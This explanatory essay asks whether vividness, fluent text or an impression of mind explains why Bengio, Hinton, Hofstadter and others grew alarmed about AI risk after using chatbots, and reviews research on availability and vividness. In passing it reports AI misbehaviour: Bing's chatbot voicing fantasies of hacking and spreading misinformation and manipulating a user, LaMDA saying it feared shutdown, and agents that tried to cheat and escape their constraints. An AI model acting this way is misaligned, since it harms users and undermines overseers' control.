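# Vividness, fluency and anthropomorphism in belief change after chatting with GPT-4

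## The claim that conversation, not argument, changed minds about AI risk

In 2022 and 2023, some researchers, journalists and officials began to take seriously the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Several of them said that talking with a chatbot had changed their minds, although books making the case for worry had been available for years. One psychological explanation for the timing is that conversation persuaded people because it was vivid and because the text was fluent and seemed to come from a mind.

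The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the pattern in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). A company releases a new model, people play with it and find it better than the last one, and many who had not feared a catastrophe become much more worried. Carlsmith thought this reasonable for anyone the model had surprised, but he suspected that many people, himself included, were reacting to things they already had good reason to expect. The pattern also matters for policy. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* for releasing its systems gradually, partly so that people and policymakers could "personally experience the benefits and downsides".

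### Chatbots and catastrophe estimates

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Repeatedly running the program and adding a likely next piece to the text produces sentences, and eventually essays or computer code. OpenAI describes building such a model in two stages. In pre-training, developers spend months showing the program an enormous body of writing and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts well. In post-training, they make it safer and easier to use. According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT's post-training began with people writing sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and the company tuned the model towards the kind they ranked highly.

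ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and was free to use. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which had finished training early that year. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, at first for paying subscribers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases major new chatbot engine* (2023). It was considerably more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put its score on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, at around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%.

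A catastrophe estimate, often called "p(doom)" in the field, is a stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, given by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert on its panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

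People's estimates of AI risk also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events. So a person who goes from 5% to 10% after an evening with GPT-4 may have changed their mind, or may only have interpreted the question differently.

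### What anyone could read before ChatGPT

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reason to protect itself and gather resources. The second idea is called instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. His central worry is the gap between the objective people write down for a machine and what they want. Grace and colleagues quote an earlier version of this worry, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

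A numerical estimate was also available in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which reproduced a survey in which AI researchers' median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%.

Published results had also shown how well language models could write before GPT-4 was released. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and tested whether people could tell its short news articles from real ones. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) repeated the test with several kinds of text. Readers distinguished human writing from that of the older GPT-2 correctly 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3 their accuracy fell to 49.9%, which is chance level, but they were about as confident in their answers. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5 the multiple-choice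 part of the bar exam. It answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and they expected a language model to pass that part in the near future. A careful reader should therefore have predicted roughly the exam result that GPT-4 got three months later.

The case for danger and the evidence of fluent machine writing had both been public for at least a year before ChatGPT, although few people read technical papers carefully, and none of these publications showed what it was like to ask such a system your own question and get a sensible answer.

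### The claim in four premises

Stated so that evidence can bear on it, the psychological claim runs as follows.

1. Some people became more concerned about catastrophe from AI in 2022 and 2023.
2. They became more concerned after using a chatbot themselves.
3. Written evidence of similar content had moved the same people less.
4. The vividness of the conversation, the fluency of the text or the impression of a mind explains the difference.

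Vivid information here means information that is concrete, close at hand, easy to picture and emotionally engaging. Fluency can mean that a text is well written, but psychologists also study processing fluency, which is how easy the text feels to take in. The impression of a mind is the judgment that something can think and act, or can feel. A person could respond to any one of these without the others. For example, someone might be shaken by GPT-4's working computer code while being sure that GPT-4 had no mind.

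### Probability, feeling and public statement

A rise in "concern" can be any of three changes, and much of the confusion about 2023 comes from treating them as one. A person may come to think a catastrophe is more probable after new evidence or a new experience, which philosophers and forecasters call updating. They may start to feel the danger without changing their estimate of its probability. Or they may become willing to say in public what they already thought, with no change in their estimate or their feelings.

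Carlsmith gives the clearest account of a change in feeling. He first heard about the risk in 2013, read Bostrom's book and found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but it "didn't feel real". He could picture charred cities for nuclear war and body bags for pandemics, but for AI he had only nano-bots, which he was not good at imagining. He worked on the subject for years without the risk feeling real. He had expected language models to improve fast, so when he finally tried one of the new models, little about it contradicted his explicit beliefs, but he still had a gut reaction something like a fire alarm.

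Carlsmith gives an example of how feelings can affect a probability estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6 in his example, will be "scary smart". They put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. When the model arrives and they see for themselves that it is scary smart, they jump to 50%. Had they known they would respond this way, their initial estimate should have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. News about the model can't explain the gap between 18% and 42%, because the original calculation already allowed for it. The psychological claim predicts this kind of gap, but the gap doesn't show whether the calm estimate or the frightened one was mistaken.

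On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*. The text accompanying the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* acknowledges that people can find it difficult to talk about the most severe risks, and says one aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts share the concern. A researcher who had privately put the risk at 10% since 2015 could have signed simply because others were signing, without any change in belief. The sentence gives no probability, so people with estimates as different as 2% and 50% could both sign it.

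### What would count against each premise

Some people's concern almost certainly rose. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* collects statements of alarm from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Douglas Hofstadter, among others. If such people had given the same estimates years earlier, that would count against the premise. But the best evidence suggests there was no mass conversion. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, about fourteen months after a similar survey that predated ChatGPT. On two questions about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the median answers were 5% and 10% in both years. The average probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers had evidently noticed the progress in AI, because their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming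 people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

This evidence is limited. The two extinction questions set no deadline, so respondents could come to expect powerful AI sooner without raising their answers. The surveys also sampled different people each time, so they could have missed individual rises and falls that cancelled out. Still, the surveys should have picked up a large effect of chatbots on the typical researcher's catastrophe estimate, and they showed no such effect.

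The link with hands-on use is a matter of dates. Someone who grew alarmed before trying a chatbot, or after reading a stranger's transcript, is a case against conversation in particular. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post from 2026, describes such a case. Its author had read about AI risk for years and had used the latest chatbots a lot, and thought them really smart, while still doubting the extreme scenarios. What broke the doubt was an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to cheat and escape their constraints. The author credits the "vividness" of the event, which fits that part of the psychological claim, but no chat was involved. (The incident was also new evidence about how such systems behave, so vividness need not have done all the work.)

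*GPT-4 Has Arrived* (AIwire, 2023) reports that on the day of GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model seemed more impressive at first than after longer use. If a first impression produced the worry about AI risk, the worry should have faded in heavy users, whereas lasting worry would suggest that they had learned something.

The comparison with written evidence is the weakest of the four premises, because it assumes that people had read any. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, more than a decade after Bostrom's book. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. If someone had never encountered the argument, changing their mind after using ChatGPT is not evidence that the argument had failed to persuade them.

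Some people changed their minds without a chatbot. In a report a few years before GPT-4, Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built, so he expected to feel about 92% sure of avoiding one when he saw them. Fairly soon after publication, he decided that this was too confident. He changed his estimate through arithmetic and some imagination, although the imagination consisted largely of asking himself how frightened he would be once such systems existed.

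Vividness, fluency and apparent mind are one explanation for the change, but there are two others. The models may have been more capable than people expected, so that people learned something new about the technology by using one. Or people may have heard respected colleagues speak out and taken their alarm as evidence, or as permission to be alarmed themselves. The psychological explanation fails if either of these accounts for the whole change. It would also fail if people who read a plain description of what a model can do became as worried as people who chatted with it.

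The release of ChatGPT changed the model's interface much more than its capabilities. The underlying model family was months old, and OpenAI already sold software developers access to its models. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that the developer product and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference in training. The biggest change was that anybody could now hold a conversation with it for free. That favours a psychological explanation of the reaction to ChatGPT, at least among people who already knew the developer version. For everyone else, the capability was new information, even though it already existed. The reaction to GPT-4 is harder to explain psychologically, because the model's measured abilities had jumped. OpenAI had predicted some of its performance from models trained with no more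 than a thousandth of the computing power, but outsiders did not have those models to extrapolate from.

Critics of the alarm often attribute it to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than the program has. A philosopher writing in Fortune (2023) called the worries groundless for language models, which he considered sophisticated sentence-completion software. The ELIZA effect alone doesn't show that the worries are groundless, because a person can be moved by the wrong feature of a conversation and still end up with a better estimate of the risk than before.

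## What people shaken by chatbots in 2022 and 2023 said had moved them

Most of the best-known people who grew alarmed in 2022 and 2023 said that a language model had done something they thought was decades away, and that they had to reconsider how soon machines would match people. A few said they felt that something was there on the other side of the conversation. People in this group rarely said that fluent text had won them over. Only some of the beliefs that changed were about catastrophe.

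### Bengio's change of timeline

The fullest account comes from Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the programs that language models are built from. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says that he read a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood "intellectually" the danger that a machine's behaviour might not match human intentions, but had not digested it emotionally. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his own laboratory were so much less competent than people that he found it difficult to feel a threat.

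In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview recorded in autumn 2023, Bengio also recalls supervising a master's student, David Krueger, who was already very concerned about these questions. Bengio paid little attention, assuming the benefits of AI would arrive long before the dangers. He admits he didn't really want to look in uncomfortable places.

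When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. They supported his view that such programs were still far from what psychologists call "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, though, he grew more and more impressed. ChatGPT had very nearly mastered language, which he had not expected, and in most cases it at least appeared to reason. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little besides the computing power, the length of training and the data. He had also spent more than two years on his own method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

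He then began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told Obsolete that the pieces fitted together like "one plus one equals two": researchers didn't know how to make such a system safe, and it might arrive in five years.

Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of soon causing a catastrophe. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe in roughly that period is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If they raise the chance of arrival to 90%, the estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, even though they think the technology is no more dangerous than before. If a question has no time limit, like those Grace and colleagues asked about extinction, the estimate might hardly change.

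Bengio's account supports part of the psychological claim. The written argument had raised his awareness without changing his course, and the danger felt real only after he had used a working system. But his opinion changed over weeks of use, as the program did better than he had expected, rather than through a dazzling first impression. At first he looked for faults and was reassured to find them.

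### Hinton's jokes and digital copies

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and began warning in public that AI could wipe out humanity. He has named two causes, one of which was seeing a language model explain a joke. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* quotes him telling a University of Toronto seminar that PaLM, a Google model, "could actually explain why a joke was funny". Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, cites a Wired report that Hinton had made up the joke himself. If he did, the model's training text could not have contained an explanation of it.

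Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, tells a similar story about ChatGPT. Fox News had asked Hinton for an interview, and one of the one-line replies he tried out was "Fox News is an oxy moron." He asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT first answered that the line meant Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the painkiller OxyContin. Hinton was astonished, although he had given the program a fairly large hint. Rothman also reports that Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, whereas Altman predicted that GPT-4's effect on people would fade with use.

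The other cause was an argument about hardware. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long thought computer models weren't as powerful as the brain. In his last years at Google, he tried to design chips that would work more like brains. A neural network's parameters are the strengths of its connections, which an ordinary computer stores as numbers. Hinton's chips would have built them into the physical circuit. Rothman reports Hinton's estimate that this would cut power use from a megawatt to thirty watts. But nobody could copy what one chip had learned onto another, so each would have to "go to school", and its knowledge would be lost when the chip stopped working.

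Working on this alternative seems to have made him see how much digital machines gain from copying. Developers can run thousands of copies of one network and give each copy different material. Each copy computes changes to the connection strengths based on its material. The developers combine these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one learns from all the material. Fortune (2023) quotes Hinton telling the BBC that it is "as if you had 10,000 people" and everybody automatically knew whatever one of them learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences. Bengio, who makes the same argument and credits Hinton for explaining it, puts the capacity of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for about six and a half years to convey one gigabyte.

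Hinton also estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, and said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person (Hamilton, 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*). By those figures, the model stores tens of thousands of times as much knowledge per connection, so Hinton suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm than people do. The comparison is rough, because brains also use their connections to see, move and keep a body alive, and no person has read as much as GPT-4's developers trained it on.

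People don't learn from chatting with a model that digital networks can share what they know by copying connection strengths. Hinton knew this long before ChatGPT, but the networks had since become good enough for the advantage to matter. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, a report of a lecture from October 2023, also gives rapid advances in language models, coupled with the advantages of copying, as his reasons. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from December 2024, he said he had always thought before then that superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. So his main change, like Bengio's, was about timing.

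One of his remarks even reverses the usual claim about fluency. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, quotes him comparing AI to aliens who have landed without people quite realising it, "because they speak very good English". On that view fluent text makes a strange system seem familiar, and so delays alarm. (Hinton was plainly affected all the same. He told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months.)

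### Hofstadter's terror and his scorn

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a well-known book about minds, mathematics and self-reference, grew up with computers so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. He expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind, but in an interview released in June 2023 he said that this belief was collapsing. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes his list of what had shaken it, which runs from the chess computer Deep Blue through Go programs and machine translation to programs that answer difficult questions and write poetry. Part of him now expected machines to eclipse people within five years, part of him said twenty, and another part had no idea.

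Hofstadter thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but he dwelt more on the prospect that people would become a very small phenomenon compared with something they could no longer understand. He had never believed that a network passing signals in only one direction could think deeply, and the success of such networks made him suspect that the human mind was less complex than he had supposed when he wrote his books. Much of this distress is about the worth of human minds, which an estimate of catastrophe risk doesn't measure.

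His fear was also older than chatbots. In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes a 2014 meeting at Google where Hofstadter told about twenty engineers that he was terrified. His main example was EMI, a program that composed music in the style of Chopin. At a leading music school, many of the faculty had mistaken an EMI piece for real Chopin. So the 2023 interview partly made public what Hofstadter had been telling smaller audiences for years, though language models had made his fear more urgent.

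About ten days after the interview, The Atlantic published an essay in which Hofstadter was scathing about GPT-4. A reader had sent him a text the model had written in his voice, explaining why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder quotes him calling it "a travesty from top to bottom". Hofstadter, who had written about the ELIZA effect decades earlier, said he was baffled that so many insightful people, including friends of his, let such systems do intellectual work for them. He still considered the models dangerous. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him calling them "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery.

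The two statements are compatible. In the interview he discussed how fast machines were improving, and said they still made many mistakes. In the essay he judged one text on a subject he knew better than anyone alive, and its fluency didn't impress him. But the statements undermine the simple story that a chat with GPT-4 charmed him into fear, because the text in the essay didn't come from a conversation of his own and he thought it was bad.

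### Conversations that seemed to have someone in them

The impression of a mind is much clearer in two accounts from Google, both about LaMDA, a conversational model that the company had not released to the public. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the researcher who had organised the 2014 meeting, wrote in The Economist in June 2022 that he "felt the ground shift" under his feet during his exchanges with LaMDA, and that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Among other things, the model impressed him with its answers about what several children in a scene were thinking and feeling about one another.

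Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, went further and concluded that LaMDA was a person. He had begun talking to it in 2021 to test whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. The conversations turned to rights and personhood, and its replies included statements that it was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine told The Washington Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him in July 2022. Agüera y Arcas, who had a similar impression of LaMDA, was one of the managers who reviewed Lemoine's evidence and rejected it.

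Neither man's account was about extinction. In 2022 Lemoine was worried for LaMDA, and he wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. By early 2023 he was also writing about danger to people, chiefly from the power of such systems to manipulate their users. The impression that a program has a mind could help lead to such alarm, but it isn't enough by itself, because someone who thinks a program is a person may feel protective towards it.

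Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had the most famous conversation of the period in February 2023, when he spent about two hours chatting with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft later said the chatbot was running on an early version of GPT-4. Roose asked it about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. Its replies included fantasies about hacking and spreading misinformation. It then called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, said it loved Roose and told him he was unhappily married. He wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

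Roose said in his column that he knew the program was predicting words, and he didn't claim that it had feelings. He had thought the main problem with chatbots was factual error, but he now thought it was their influence on users, because they might persuade people to do harmful things. His unease was surely due in part to the eerie intimacy of the replies. It was also in part a reasonable response to the news that one of the world's largest software companies had released a product that behaved in ways the company plainly didn't intend. Anyone could learn about that behavior from the transcript, which the newspaper published in full.

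### Colleagues, briefings and demonstrations

David Brooks, a New York Times columnist, had thought of chatbots as inanimate tools that borrow from human thinking. In July 2023 he came across Hofstadter's interview, phoned him and argued the point. Brooks wrote afterwards that Hofstadter's words had shaken him, because Hofstadter understood the human mind as well as anybody. Brooks still believed that the programs weren't really thinking, but "a lot less fervently" than a week earlier. Although he had been living with ChatGPT and its uncertainties for months, he attributed that week's change to an expert's opinion.

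Bengio and Hinton seem not to have influenced each other in this way. Bengio told Time that they had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". But they had worked in the same small field for decades and were reacting to the same few programs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started from different assumptions.

Politicians mostly saw the technology through examples that other people had chosen for them. In October 2023, Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that President Biden was as impressed and alarmed as anyone. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, bad computer-written poetry and a demonstration of voice cloning. Reed added that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and found plenty more to worry about. Nearly all of these examples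 are vivid, but only the poetry resembles using a chatbot. This is also an aide's account, given on the day Biden signed an executive order on AI.

Altman gave members of the House of Representatives a live demonstration of ChatGPT at a dinner in May 2023, the night before he testified to the Senate. Mike Johnson, a Republican congressman, told CNBC that it had amazed many of those present, though that doesn't mean it frightened them. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, did report fear. In January 2023 he wrote in The New York Times that unregulated AI freaked him out, and he had ChatGPT write the essay's opening paragraph. The essay doesn't show that he was calmer before he used the program.

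Senator Chris Murphy's case suggests that a striking story can mislead people. In March 2023 he posted on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, though nobody had programmed it to, and that something was coming for which people weren't ready. Mitchell and other AI researchers replied that he had badly misdescribed the system. ChatGPT had not decided to learn anything; OpenAI had trained it on text that included some chemistry. No programmer wrote the chemistry in by hand, so Murphy was pointing to a real and surprising fact about language models, but he described it as a choice by the machine. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, had made a similar claim in a talk that month, so he may well have got the idea from other people and not from a chat.

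### The causes people named

The table sorts the main cases by the cause each person gave. Where someone gave more than one, the cause that did most to start the change comes first.

| Stated cause | Person | Belief that changed | Own use of a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at capability, then argument | Bengio | How soon human-level AI will arrive, then how controllable it is | Yes, over weeks |
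| Surprise at capability, with argument | Hinton | Whether digital intelligence will soon surpass the human kind | Yes |
| Surprise at capability | Hofstadter | How soon machines will eclipse people, and how complex minds are | Not the main cause he gave |
| Surprise at behaviour | Roose | Which harm from chatbots matters most | Yes, one evening |
| Sense of a mind | Agüera y Arcas | How close a model is to real understanding | Yes |
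| Sense of a mind | Lemoine | Whether LaMDA is a person | Yes, over months |
| Other people | Brooks | How sure he was that chatbots don't think | Not the cause he gave |

The people who came to fear for humanity's future mainly cited what the models could do, while the two who were moved most by a sense of a mind drew conclusions about the model itself. The division isn't perfect, since Hofstadter also said in his interview that the newest programs felt as if there might be an "I" behind them. Hinton believes that language models understand what they write, and he ended his October 2023 lecture by suggesting that they may even have subjective experience. But he presented that as a consequence of his theory of experience, not as his reason for worrying.

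### Why people's own explanations are weak evidence

People are often wrong about what influenced them. The standard source for this finding is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly all the shoppers denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

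In another of their studies, which is closer to the present case, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read it in full, and others read versions with passages cut. The cuts made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, yet most of those who had read the passages said the passages had increased the scene's impact. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their reactions by applying a widely shared theory about what causes such reactions, without observing the actual cause. An outsider with the same theory would give the same explanation.

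Capability is the most common reason in the table, which is roughly what one would expect whether or not it was the main cause. To an AI researcher, the obvious theory is that scientists change their minds because of surprising results. "It explained my joke" sounds like a result, but few researchers would give "It wrote to me in such a friendly, confident way" as their reason, even if it were the true one. Bengio himself says that cognitive biases are most likely still involved in his thinking.

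The published versions also disagree in small ways. Bengio writes that his immediate response to ChatGPT was to look for its failures, whereas Time reports a "visceral" reaction. Both could be true, but the first suggests scepticism and the second shock. Hinton's joke involves PaLM in one account and ChatGPT in another, though these may well be separate occasions. The Fox News episode probably came after his alarm had begun, since a request for an interview about AI suggests that he was already in the news. Journalists also add errors. A BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that.

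K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking while they do a task, but are much less reliable when they explain afterwards why they did it. By that standard, the best evidence is what someone wrote or did at the time. Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so he was publicly worried within about four months of ChatGPT's release. (Hinton declined to sign it, saying that China would not stop.) Dates like these can show that worry followed use, but not which feature of the program caused it.

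### The people who did not change their minds

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, told Rothman that he was "not scared of A.I." He ran AI research at Meta and had once worked under Hinton. He had the same training as the other two winners and knew about the same chatbots. He expected engineers to find it relatively easy to give machines objectives that match people's own, and thought that a desire to dominate had nothing to do with intelligence. He also pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, which no AI system of the time could do. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, shared the stage with Hinton at the Toronto seminar and called his warnings about extinction "an interesting thought experiment". She dated her own anxiety about AI to 2018 and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited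 Facebook users' data.

LeCun and Li are famous enough for reporters to ask their views. Most people who tried ChatGPT, found it useful or silly and didn't change their minds left no account, because an unchanged opinion isn't news. There are hints of how many there were. According to The Decoder, only four of 22 leading AI experts in a 2023 round-up by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum believed that AI could end the world. That autumn, Bengio guessed that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to the question had risen from 0.1% to perhaps 5%.

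People whose views didn't change rarely left a record, and this can make a small effect look large. Suppose 1,000 senior researchers try a chatbot. Twenty become much more worried about catastrophe, twenty become less worried because it makes stupid mistakes, and 960 don't change their minds. The average hasn't moved, but journalists will profile some of the first twenty, and readers will see many sincere accounts of a chatbot changing an expert's mind. Shalev Lifshitz, a computer science student who attended Hinton's October lecture, left one of the few records of an unchanged view. He had argued with Hinton about whether ChatGPT understands anything. He found Hinton's points very interesting, but said he was still on the fence.

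## Vividness and availability: whether striking information persuades more

Vivid messages seem to persuade people slightly more than plain ones on average, but the effect varies a great deal between experiments. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with advertisements and health warnings. Hinton's joke is easier to remember than GPT-4's score on the bar exam, but that doesn't mean it is much more persuasive.

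### A property of information and a way of judging

Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, use the definition from Nisbett and Ross's 1980 book, which describes vivid information as concrete, close at hand, easy to picture and emotionally engaging. A conversation with GPT-4 meets most of this definition because the reply answers the user's own question and appears on their own screen. But many conversations, such as those about spreadsheet formulas, are not emotionally engaging.

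Nisbett and Ross expected people to give vivid information more weight than it deserves. In one of their examples, someone answers the evidence on smoking by mentioning a man who smoked three packs a day and lived to ninety-nine. The man adds a single case to statistics about a very large number of smokers, so he should hardly change anyone's opinion.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is known as the availability heuristic. Someone who wants to know the divorce rate in their town, for example, might think of acquaintances who have divorced. The heuristic usually works fairly well, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

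In one of their experiments, students listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Students who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 others. A separate group of 99 students said whether the list contained more men or more women. Eighty wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more common.

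Availability doesn't require vividness. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in the third position, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. Words that begin with K aren't especially vivid, but people find it easier to search their memory by first letter.

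Vividness doesn't have to work through availability either. Blondé and Girandola describe a study by Shedler and Manis in which photographs made arguments easier to recall and also changed people's judgments, but a statistical analysis gave no sign that the first effect had caused the second. But in another experiment they cite, by Reyes and colleagues, vivid information affected judgment only after a delay, as one would expect if people were relying on memory. If conversations with chatbots work the same way, people should be more worried a few days after a striking one than right after it.

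### Ease of recall and the number of examples

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) pointed out a flaw in the experiment with famous names. Students found the famous names easier to recall, but they also recalled more of them. They might have judged by the feeling of ease, as Tversky and Kahneman thought, or by comparing how many men and women they recalled.

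To separate the two, Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or the same number on which they had behaved unassertively. Most people can easily think of eight or nine, but find it very difficult to get past ten. The students then answered questions rating their own assertiveness from 1 to 10. Those who listed 12 assertive acts rated themselves less assertive than those who listed 6, averaging 5.2 against 6.3, even though they had recalled more examples. With unassertive acts the pattern reversed, and students averaged 6.2 after listing 12 and 5.2 after listing 6. They seem to have taken the difficulty of the task as a sign that the behaviour wasn't typical of them.

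The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern, and that result was significant. Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether students with the longer task had padded their lists with weak examples. In a sample of the long lists, the last two examples were at least as clear as the last two on the short lists.

In *The availability heuristic revisited*, a later experiment, 28 students estimated frequencies rather than rating their own assertiveness. They gave the lowest estimates when they believed that something irrelevant was helping them to remember, and the highest when they believed that something was getting in the way. So people can apparently discount a feeling of ease if they know where it came from. But the sample was very small, and the blog Replication Index has suggested that Schwarz's results in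 general may be difficult to replicate.

If the finding holds, someone who has to list twelve ways AI could kill everyone may end up less worried about AI than someone who has to list two, because the last few are hard to think of. Carlsmith similarly could picture little besides nano-bots, but he based his estimate on arguments rather than examples.

### The small average effect on persuasion

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on vividness. Blondé and Girandola quote their conclusion that the effect was "weak if existent at all". One defence of the popular view was that laboratory experiments might miss the effect because participants have nothing else to attend to. Outside the laboratory, a vivid message has to compete for attention and may win it.

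*Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) describes how Frey and Eagly tested this defence in 1993. They played people a vivid or a dull recording and let some of them attend to whatever they liked. Among those people, the vivid recording was less persuasive than the dull one, and a second experiment had the same result.

Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vividness shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who received the vivid message was more favourable to its conclusion than about 62% of those who received the dull one, where 50% would mean no effect. Without the most extreme results, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22. The individual effects ranged from −0.46 to 2.22, and the largest came from an experiment that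 compared a personal testimony with statistics.

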